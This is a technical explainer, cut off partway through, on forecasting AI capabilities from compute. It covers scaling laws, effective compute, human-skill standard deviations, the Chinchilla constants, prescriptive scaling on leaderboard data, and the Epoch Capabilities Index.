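# Forecasting AI capabilities with compute–benchmark scaling laws and with human-calibrated skill trends

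## Two ways to turn compute into a capability forecast

Compute-based forecasting estimates what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do from the amount of computation used to build them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the past decade's advances in AI capabilities largely to larger training runs. To extend that trend, a forecaster needs a projection of how fast computation will grow and a conversion rate from computation to capability.

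The rate at which compute converts into capability is the harder quantity to estimate. Some forecasters fit a curve relating compute to benchmark scores, called a compute–benchmark scaling law. Others place AI systems within the distribution of human skill and measure how far each tenfold increase in compute moves them up it. This is called a human-calibrated skill trend.

### Raw and effective compute

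A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications, used to train it. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a tenfold increase and 3 OOMs is a thousandfold increase.

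Raw operations are an incomplete measure, because developers also find better ways to train. OpenAI probably spent less training compute on GPT-5 than on its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests. A forecaster who looked at training compute alone would rank the two models the wrong way round. Effective compute is the usual repair. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as a product:

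effective compute = software × physical compute

"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten spent with 2020 algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expresses gains in this efficiency as the increase in raw computation that would have produced the same performance without any algorithmic innovation.

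Because the two factors multiply, their OOMs add. Studies of language models estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year (0.5 OOMs), though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Adding 0.7 OOMs from raw compute gives about 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, or fifteenfold growth. The uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency alone gives a range of tenfold to thirtyfold.

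Effective compute can't be measured directly. A developer can log the number of operations, but the software multiplier has to be inferred by comparing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two such comparisons: how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same capability, and how much more capable a later model is with the same compute.

The multiplier may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), such that training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old one on C. If f is constant, one number describes the improvement. But in a hypothetical case, a new algorithm might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two in a small experiment and a factor of ten in the largest runs. Two forecasters could then assign different effective compute to the same model only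 because they used multipliers from different scales.

Training compute, raw or effective, also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. This matters more now because reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better when they use more computation on each problem.

### Scores as a function of compute

A benchmark is a standardised test that researchers use to compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. The usual result is the share of tasks that a system gets right, and the error is the share that it gets wrong. In its simplest form, a compute–benchmark scaling law makes error a power law in training compute:

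error = a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and the forecaster estimates the constants a and b from existing models. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the power law is a straight line, here with slope −b, and the forecaster extrapolates by extending the line.

Suppose that ten times the compute cuts error from 20% to 10%. Then 10^(−b) = 0.5, so b = log10(2) ≈ 0.30. A second OOM of compute cuts error to 5%, and a third cuts it to 2.5%. Cutting error from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20, takes log10(20)/0.30 ≈ 4.3 OOMs, or roughly 20,000 times as much compute.

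Extending the same curve backwards to a thousandth of the compute gives an impossible error of 160%. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve, which levels off near the score from random guessing at the bottom and near the benchmark's ceiling at the top.

Work on neural scaling laws took off in 2020. Two early papers of that year, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, appear in the bibliography of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The best-known laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, and a forecaster needs a further fitted step to get from loss to a benchmark score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a 2023 forecast on the version that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated a year earlier:

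L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D the amount of training data. Epoch AI's central values for the exponents α and β are 0.34 and 0.28. More compute allows a larger model and more data, which shrink the N and D terms respectively. Neither can reduce E, the minimum loss, so the loss falls more slowly as it approaches E, even if the power-law terms hold exactly.

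Models have improved predictably with scale across six orders of magnitude in size. No theorem guarantees this observed pattern, and it may fail at levels of compute or data beyond those tried so far.

### Skill in human standard deviations

A score of 90% means little without knowing how hard the test is, so it helps to compare it with human results. A system at the 84th percentile outscores 84% of the reference population, the group of people whose scores define the scale. Percentiles crowd together at the top of the scale. The 99th and 99.9th are only 0.9 points apart, but one person in a hundred reaches the 99th and one in a thousand reaches the 99.9th.

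Standard deviations deal with the crowding. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their mean, and in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of it. A z-score is a position in the distribution, in SDs above or below the mean. The human-calibrated method converts percentiles into z-scores and divides the gain by the growth in effective compute:

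z = Φ⁻¹(percentile)

slope = Δz / Δlog10(effective compute)

Φ is the function that turns a z-score into a percentile under a normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ reverses it, and Δ means "change in". The result is the SD-per-OOM slope.

If one system is at the 50th percentile and its successor, trained with ten times the effective compute, is at the 84th, the slope is about 1 SD per OOM, because Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If the slope stays constant, a second OOM brings the 98th percentile (2 SDs) and a third brings the 99.9th (3 SDs). The gains shrink from 34 percentile points to 14 to about 2, even though each is about 1 SD.

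The method's present form comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, written in June 2025 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He illustrates the scale with a profession of two million people, in which one SD above the median is about rank 300,000, two SDs is rank 50,000, three SDs is rank 2,700 and four SDs is rank 63. Five SDs is just above the best person in the field. He estimates the slope at a bit above 1 SD per OOM, based partly on exam percentiles of successive OpenAI models, and calls the error bars huge.

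Greenblatt also acknowledges that he wants SDs within a profession, but some of his evidence uses SDs across a general population, such as people who take the SAT, an American college admission test. He doubts that this changes his conclusion much relative to his other sources of error. In principle, it can change a slope substantially, because a selected group usually scores higher and varies less. Suppose all test takers average 80 points on an exam with an SD of 10, while practising experts average 90 with an SD of 5. A system that improves from 80 points to 90 goes from 0 to +1 SD among test takers but from −2 to 0 SD among experts, so its slope is twice as steep when measured against experts.

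### From one unit to the other

If human scores on a benchmark are roughly normal, and somebody has recorded their mean and their spread (the SD), a forecaster can restate a scaling law in human units:

z = (score − mean) / spread

Suppose people average 80% on the benchmark from the scaling-law example, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 percentage points. The system with 20% error is then at the human mean, and the system with 10% error is one SD above it, at the 84th percentile, so the two worked examples describe the same pair of systems. But their extrapolations diverge. The table shows this for a developer who keeps the algorithms fixed, so that raw and effective compute rise together.

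| Compute, relative to the first system | Error under the scaling law | The same law in human SDs | Constant slope of 1 SD per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | +1 | +1 |
| 100 | 5% | +1.5 | +2 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | +1.75 | +3 |

At any point on the curve, the scaling law's slope in human units is about 2.3 × b × error / spread, so it halves whenever error halves. A perfect score on this benchmark is 2 SDs above the human mean, so no system can show more skill than that. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates models. Scores alone then can't show whether skill has stopped growing or the questions have become too easy.

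The approximation is also weakest near the maximum score. A bell curve with a mean of 80% and an SD of 10 percentage points would put about 2% of people above 100%. If the human percentile of a score is known, applying Φ⁻¹ to it avoids this problem, because it needs only the system's rank and not the shape of the score distribution. But it still assumes that the underlying skill follows a bell curve.

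A benchmark score can't be restated in human standard deviations (SDs) without knowing the spread of human scores. Suppose a system scores 90% where people average 80%. If the human SD is 20 points, the system is half an SD above the mean, at about the 69th percentile. If the SD is 10 points, the system is at the 84th percentile. If it is 2 points, the system is five SDs above the mean, past the best of two million people. The mean alone shows only whether the system is above or below average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that leading models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, but a forecaster can't get an SD-per-OOM slope from that comparison.

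Besides using different units of capability, the two methods usually measure compute differently. The scaling law uses raw training compute, while the human-calibrated trend uses effective compute. This matters little within a family of models that one developer trains by one recipe, but it matters when comparing models from different years. If systems gain 1 SD per OOM of effective compute, and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, they gain 1.2 SDs a year. A forecaster who applied the same slope to raw compute, which grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, would predict a gain of only 0.7 SDs. One who measured the yearly gain correctly but attributed all of it to raw compute would report a slope of 1.7 SDs per OOM, which would include the effect of better algorithms. Comparing two slopes therefore requires checking whether each is per OOM of raw or effective compute.

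### Timelines and takeoff

Forecasters use these conversion rates to answer two questions. A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a stated capability. The forecaster estimates how much compute the capability requires and then finds the year in which developers will have that much. Epoch AI's 2023 model does this for "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if it were widely deployed. For each year, the model multiplies projected algorithmic progress, spending on the largest training run, and FLOP per dollar. The capability counts as achievable once the product exceeds the estimated requirement. The arithmetic is similar in human units. A system at +1 SD that has to reach +4 SD needs 3 OOMs at the toy slope, which takes two and a half years at 1.2 OOMs a year.

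A takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI will improve once it does most or all of AI research. Past growth in effective compute is a poor basis for this estimate because human researchers produced the past gains in algorithms, while AI systems would produce the new ones. Authors also choose different starting points. Davidson measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt starts later, when AI has fully automated research and development inside an AI company, and considers how much more capable the systems become over the following year.

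## Controlled training runs: predicting benchmark scores from compute

The best-controlled evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores comes from researchers who train the models themselves. They use one recipe (an architecture, a mixture of training text and the settings of the training algorithm) for a series of models that differ only in size and amount of training text. They fit a curve to the smaller models' scores, extend it, and compare its prediction with the score of a larger model left out of the fit. This comparison matters most because a flexible curve can fit all the smaller models closely and still mispredict the larger one.

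Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Many experiments fix the ratio of tokens to parameters, so that the amount of compute determines both N and D.

### The loss law of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best way to divide compute between size and text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. With their fitted constants, the loss law that later forecasters borrowed reads:

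L = 1.69 + 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

The constant 1.69 is the minimum loss E, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable.

To test its conclusions, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. The formula predicts only loss, so it could not have forecast the size of that gain.

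The constants themselves didn't hold up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the vector graphics of a published figure and fitted the same formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482 × N^(−0.35) + 2085 × D^(−0.37)

They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, and the published paper rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

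The original and corrected constants both give a loss of about 2.0 for Gopher, a 2021 model, but their predictions differ more at larger scales. For a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, the original constants give a loss of 1.80 and the corrected ones give 1.88. The original prediction is below 1.82, the lowest loss that the corrected law allows at any scale.

The form of the law is also open to doubt. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their lowest losses curved slightly when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, so projections from the smallest models differed from those from larger ones, but they left this curvature out of the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement formula that caps the loss at the level of random guessing and adds a term for overfitting, which matters when developers run short of text and repeat it. This formula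 gave the better extrapolation in 16 of 18 comparisons at high compute or large datasets.

### From compute to loss to score

To get from loss to a benchmark score, most researchers have used a two-step method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach. The first step fits loss as a function of compute. The second fits the score as a function of loss, commonly with an S-curve:

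score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The loss can be measured on something other than general text. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, Meta forecast scores for its Llama 3 models by first predicting the log probability that a model would assign to each question's correct answer, then using an S-curve to convert that into accuracy.

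Predicting loss first, and then the benchmark score from loss, has practical advantages. A small model that does no better than chance on a benchmark may still assign slightly more probability to the right answers than an even smaller one, so researchers can measure progress before the score rises. Data for the second step are also easy to collect. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that each training run produces many saved checkpoints, each of which supplies one pair of loss and accuracy. But the same paper reports that fitting its loss-to-benchmark step accurately requires losses on more than 200 separate validation sets (texts kept out of training).

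*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies a recipe that enlarges the model during training. The paper fits scaling laws to runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then tests them on one model trained with eight times the largest of those budgets. That model's loss, the probability it assigned to correct answers, and its score on a composite of benchmarks all matched the predicted curves. This is one run of one recipe, but it is a true forecast of a larger model.

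The method's weakness is that errors in the first step carry over into the second, which can magnify them. On an S-curve that climbs 75 points in total with k = 10, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 shifts the predicted score by almost 4 points near the middle of the curve but hardly at all near the ends.

### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues drop the intermediate step. Their direct law is

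−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four options, for instance, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

When accuracy is high, −log Q is close to the error rate (at 90% accuracy it is 0.105), so the formula is approximately a power law for error. When accuracy is low, the curve of accuracy against compute bends upward instead of flattening, which produces the S-shape seen on several benchmarks.

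The study covers 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The training mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The twelve benchmarks include school science questions (ARC, SciQ), common-sense questions (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande), trivia (TriviaQA, WebQS), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval, LBPP).

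For the main test, the researchers held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the law on runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. The error on LBPP was 1.5 points, which is 13% of the score because scores on that benchmark are low.

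For comparison, they also fitted a "broken" scaling law, which has several extra constants that let the slope change once. Its predictions were off by 2.5 points on average. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the reasons to prefer the simpler one are that it has fewer constants and avoided some large errors.

The two-step method did worse on the same data, with average relative errors of 6.4% and 6.7% for its two variants, compared with 2.0% for the direct law. But the direct law's average is 4.7% in the benchmark-by-benchmark results, so the comparison supports the ranking more strongly than the exact margin. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step S-curve fit the smaller models more closely than the broken law did but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

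For models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, the right-hand side of the direct law becomes A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β), which is the 2022 loss law without its constant term. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by 1.8 points. Another version predicts how often a model solves a programming problem in k tries, and its held-out error was 2.8 points.

The researchers fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because weaker results were too noisy. They report that the fits become brittle below a compute threshold that varies by task. When they trained a second series on C4, a collection of web pages, several general tasks still followed the law, but performance on code and mathematics stayed near chance. The C4 series alone would therefore have given no basis for predicting the first series' programming scores.

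### How many tasks follow a simple curve

A few months earlier, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) had reached a much less encouraging result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that a linear scaling law closely fit 18 of them (39%).

"Linear" here has a specific meaning. It refers to the second step of the two-step method. A task counted as predictable if its score fell close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as the exponential of the loss. Lourie and colleagues state no numerical cut-off for "close", so another reader of the same plots might count a few tasks more or fewer. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

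- inverse: the score falls as loss improves;
- nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way;
- noisy: the score improves, but with wide scatter;
- trendless: no clear relation;
- breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, so that an S-curve describes it better than a line.

The 39% is therefore not a success rate for the direct law. That law can follow an S-shape, so it might fit some of the breakthrough tasks, and near-chance results were removed before fitting. It was also tested on twelve popular benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks include items from BIG-Bench, a large and deliberately varied collection. Given these differences, both findings can be right. A forecaster can expect an error of a few points on an established benchmark where small models already make progress, but should expect less reliable predictions on a task picked at random.

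A forecaster should worry more about how easily the trends changed with the set-up. For example, they depended on which text researchers used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4 and others on the RedPajama corpus. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models scored better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored better at a given loss on program code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when plotted against C4 loss and separate curves when plotted against code loss. This problem arises when researchers use loss to compare models trained on different corpora, so a direct law fitted to one training recipe avoids it.

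Other reversals came from the details of testing. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, with some of the same training corpora. On Commonsense QA, one group's scores rose and fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On the reading test BoolQ, one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend that appeared in the other group's results. MMLU scores rose in both groups' results, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

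A forecaster can fix some of this by testing every model the same way and covering a wide range of compute. These steps still don't explain why a score would stay flat or fall while the loss improves smoothly.

### Why smooth loss can give abrupt scores

One reason is all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong, and errors at each step are independent. Suppose also that the chance of getting each step wrong halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

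| Relative compute | Error per step | Problems solved | −log(share solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | 5.11 |
| 10 | 20% | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 34.9% | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 59.9% | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 77.6% | 0.25 |

On a hundred such problems, the smallest model would probably solve none or one, and you couldn't predict from that result a score of 35% two OOMs later. Marking each step separately would instead show steady improvement, with scores of 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%.

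The last column suggests why the direct law fits some such tasks. The chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each step, so its logarithm is a sum over the steps, and −log Q roughly halves each time, as the error per step does. This helps only if the smallest models solve enough problems to give a measurable Q.

Multiple-choice questions also have a threshold, because a model gets credit only when it assigns the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. If the right answer's probability climbs from 20% to 30% while the most likely wrong answer stays at 35%, the model still scores zero. At 36%, it gets full credit. Averaging over many questions of varying difficulty smooths this out, but if most questions are about equally hard, the model starts getting many of them right within the same narrow range of compute, and the benchmark score jumps.

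Researchers have argued over these jumps, usually called "emergence", since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at scale. The best-known reply, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, is that many of the jumps are artefacts of scoring and disappear under a finer metric, such as partial credit. Lourie and colleagues accept this for some tasks but cite later work in which other jumps persisted. Krajewski and colleagues likewise distinguish jumps caused by thresholds in the metric from real breaks that occur once loss drops below a certain level.

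Partial credit makes the curve easier to extend, but forecasters often want to know when a system will complete the whole task. In the ten-step example, they must predict the error rate per step and then raise the corresponding success rate to the tenth power, which magnifies any mistake. If they predict an error rate of 10% per step and the true rate is 12%, they will forecast that the model solves 35% of problems when it solves 28%.

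Finer metrics also do not remove inverse scaling, where scores fall as models get larger. If most people answer a question with the same misconception, a model that better predicts human text may assign more probability to the misconception and less to the truth, so its score falls under any metric. On other tasks, the score falls at first and recovers at larger scale, so a forecaster with results from only the small models would extend the curve in the wrong direction.

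### Replacing the formula with a trained network

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, have evidence that much of the difficulty in forecasting such varied tasks comes from the formulas, rather than from the tasks being inherently unpredictable. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecasts, using 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, scored on 66 tasks throughout training. NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, together with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens of a validation text, and predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%.

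NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 for logistic scaling laws (S-curves that map loss to accuracy). The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave them the true future loss and used them only to predict accuracy from it. The logistic laws' error was about four times as high on model families that differed from the training runs in data, size and architecture as it was on familiar ones. NeuNeu also did better than the logistic laws on 13 tasks left out of its training.

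Most of the gain came from the record of past scores, since a version of the network with no information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because a logistic law uses one curve per task for all runs, while the network starts from early results of the run it is predicting. But LC-PFN, an older general-purpose network for extending learning curves, also used those early results and predicted only about as well as the logistic laws.

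So benchmark scores are more regular than an S-curve in average loss can capture, and a poor fit to a simple formula doesn't show that a task is unpredictable. The result is less widely useful for forecasting future systems. Going from 20% to 100% of a training run is a fivefold increase in compute, and the first fifth of the larger model's run must already be complete. NeuNeu was accurate on some models more than ten times larger than any in its training data, but only when it was given data from the start of their runs. The simple formulas are meant to predict the scores of models that nobody has begun to train, which NeuNeu doesn't do.

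### What a few bad labels do to a forecast

Even when a simple formula fits well, the forecast depends on the assumed ceiling on the score. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, get 40%, 28% and 19.6% of the questions wrong. Each error is 0.7 times the previous one, so the power law error = a × C^(−b) fits perfectly, with b = −log10(0.7) ≈ 0.155. The forecast for the next tenfold increase in compute is 0.7 × 19.6% = 13.7%.

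Now suppose that 5% of the questions have a wrong answer in the marking key, and that every model loses those marks however capable it is. The law needs a floor:

error = 0.05 + a × C^(−b)

Subtracting the floor leaves avoidable errors of 35%, 23% and 14.6%. These shrink by slightly different factors, 0.66 and then 0.63, so the forecaster fits a straight line to their logarithms. The line gives a factor of about 0.646 per OOM, which puts the next avoidable error at 9.5%. Adding back the 5% floor gives a forecast total error of 14.5%.

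| OOMs beyond the largest model | Forecast error, no floor | Forecast error, 5% floor | Error on correctly labelled questions (5% floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

The two forecasts differ by less than a percentage point when extrapolated by one order of magnitude of compute, but at four orders of magnitude the first predicts an error rate below 5%, which no model can achieve on this benchmark. The three observations don't show which law is right, because the curve with the floor misses them by at most 0.3 points, and on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a 28% error rate by about 1.4 points either way.

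The bad labels also conceal progress. Including the floor lowers the forecast score but raises the forecast of underlying skill. Errors on correctly labelled questions fall to 10.0% at the next order of magnitude of compute, compared with 13.7% under the plain power law. A forecaster who cares about skill rather than the published score should therefore find out how many questions are faulty before extending any curve.

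Lourie and colleagues had to exclude SIQA, a social-reasoning test, because a widely available software package had shipped it with incorrect answers. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main scaling law that a perfect score is possible, but offer a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks where a perfect score isn't possible.

### How far the forecasts reach

The successful tests predicted scores for models trained with 6.7 and 8 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, both a little under one order of magnitude. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, so these gaps amount to 14 to 16 months of growth.

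In one well-known case, OpenAI successfully forecast over a longer range. It predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval from models with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a gap of 3 OOMs. The forecast was of the average logarithm of the pass rate, a finer metric than the raw score, and Krajewski and colleagues note that performance on individual problems could still worsen with scale. One developer's success on one benchmark shows that predicting across 3 OOMs is possible, but not how often such forecasts fail.

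The published experiments are also small. The largest models in the Apple study used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 3.4 OOMs below the 10^26 FLOP of the largest runs in 2025. Extending its curves to that scale would mean extrapolating about four times as far, in OOMs, as the study tested. Epoch AI's 2023 timeline model, which uses the 2022 loss law to help estimate when transformative AI will arrive, extrapolates even further.

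The method is reliable enough to plan a training run if the developer keeps the recipe fixed, extrapolates by about one OOM, and chooses tasks on which the small models already beat chance. Under these conditions, the developer can expect predictions to be off by a few points. A new architecture or data mix requires a new series of small models, and the curve can't be fitted for a task on which every small model scores at chance.

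Most forecasters work outside the companies that train the largest models and can't run such a series at that scale. They have to compare released models from different developers, which differ in more than compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, can change scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same.

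## Released models: benchmark scores against estimated compute

Forecasters collect published benchmark scores for released models, estimate each model's training compute and fit a curve to the points. When a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), forecasters estimate compute as 6 × N × D. Otherwise they estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, if the developer discloses those.

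The points scatter widely because the models' recipes differ. A curve through the middle predicts the score of a typical model. Forecasters of frontier capability usually want to know what score a well-made model can reach, and a curve along the upper edge of the points predicts that.

### Observational scaling laws

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto gave this approach its name in a 2024 paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises it, they reduced each model's many benchmark scores to a few principal components, weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Within certain families of models, these components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

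S = k × log10(C) + b

S is a component, C is training compute, and k and b are constants for the family. Suppose two families both gain one unit for each tenfold increase in compute, but the second family's line is half a unit higher. The second family's developer then needs about a third of the compute (10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.32) to reach any given level. So the slope k measures how much S rises with each tenfold increase in compute, and the height b measures how efficiently a developer uses compute.

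Ruan and colleagues could estimate performance this way without paying for a series of training runs. But nobody has held the training recipe fixed across model families, so a difference in b could come from better algorithms, better training text, or training on questions like those in the benchmark.

### Prescriptive scaling: what a compute budget can reach

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, applies the upper-edge approach to thousands of models. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that closed in March 2025. The researchers took about 5,000 existing results and tested newer models themselves, up to March 2026. The paper gives the number of new models as 2,000 in one place and 2,400 in another, and its breakdown by family adds up to 1,346.

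Each point pairs a post-trained model's score with the compute that went into pretraining its base model. Hundreds of models can share one base, and so one value of compute. For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is log10 of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the curve's total rise above the floor, and a and β set the curve's position and steepness. The researchers require β to be zero or positive, so the curve never falls as compute rises.

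The fit penalises errors unequally to place this curve near the top of the data. A model 5 points above the curve adds 4.9 to the total penalty, while a model 5 points below it adds only 0.1. The total is smallest when about one model in fifty lies above the curve, so the curve estimates the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute.

Tracing the best model at each level would be simpler but less reliable. The best of 200 models will usually beat the best of 20, even if nothing else has changed, and a single outlier can determine the maximum. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The researchers did not investigate why, but fitting a curve through the maximum scores would have made 83% the estimate of what a base of this size can do.

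| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 82.8% | some early movement |
| BBH | hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | moved upward |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | stable |
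| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable |

The researchers tested the curves on later models by dividing the leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitting a curve to each of the first three, and checking it against models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that does not use compute.

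These errors are larger than they look, because few models are meant to score above the curve. If 96% of models fall at or below it instead of 98%, twice as many as intended have beaten it. The flat line's error of 3.6 points shows that a forecaster can get fairly close on this measure without using compute. The researchers also tested each curve only at levels of compute it already covered, so the test shows that the relation held for a few months as recipes changed, but not that it extends to larger training runs.

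In a later check covering a longer period, the leaderboard curves still lay above nearly all the best scores of the newly tested models, except on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mainly at the high-compute end. Post-training probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training can add little there, but they score far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where better post-training can still raise the attainable score.

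A second analysis in the paper estimates the boundary, or attainable score, from a model's size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimate rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Later models of a given size use more compute because they train on more text. But a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP, for which the table gives 53.9% on MATH Level 5. A forecast for a recent model based on that figure could be 40 points too low.

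### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A curve for one benchmark also stops being useful when models approach the maximum score. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. The case for a single score is that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79 if they are in the same subject category and 0.68 if they are in different ones.

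The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assigns one number to each model and two to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

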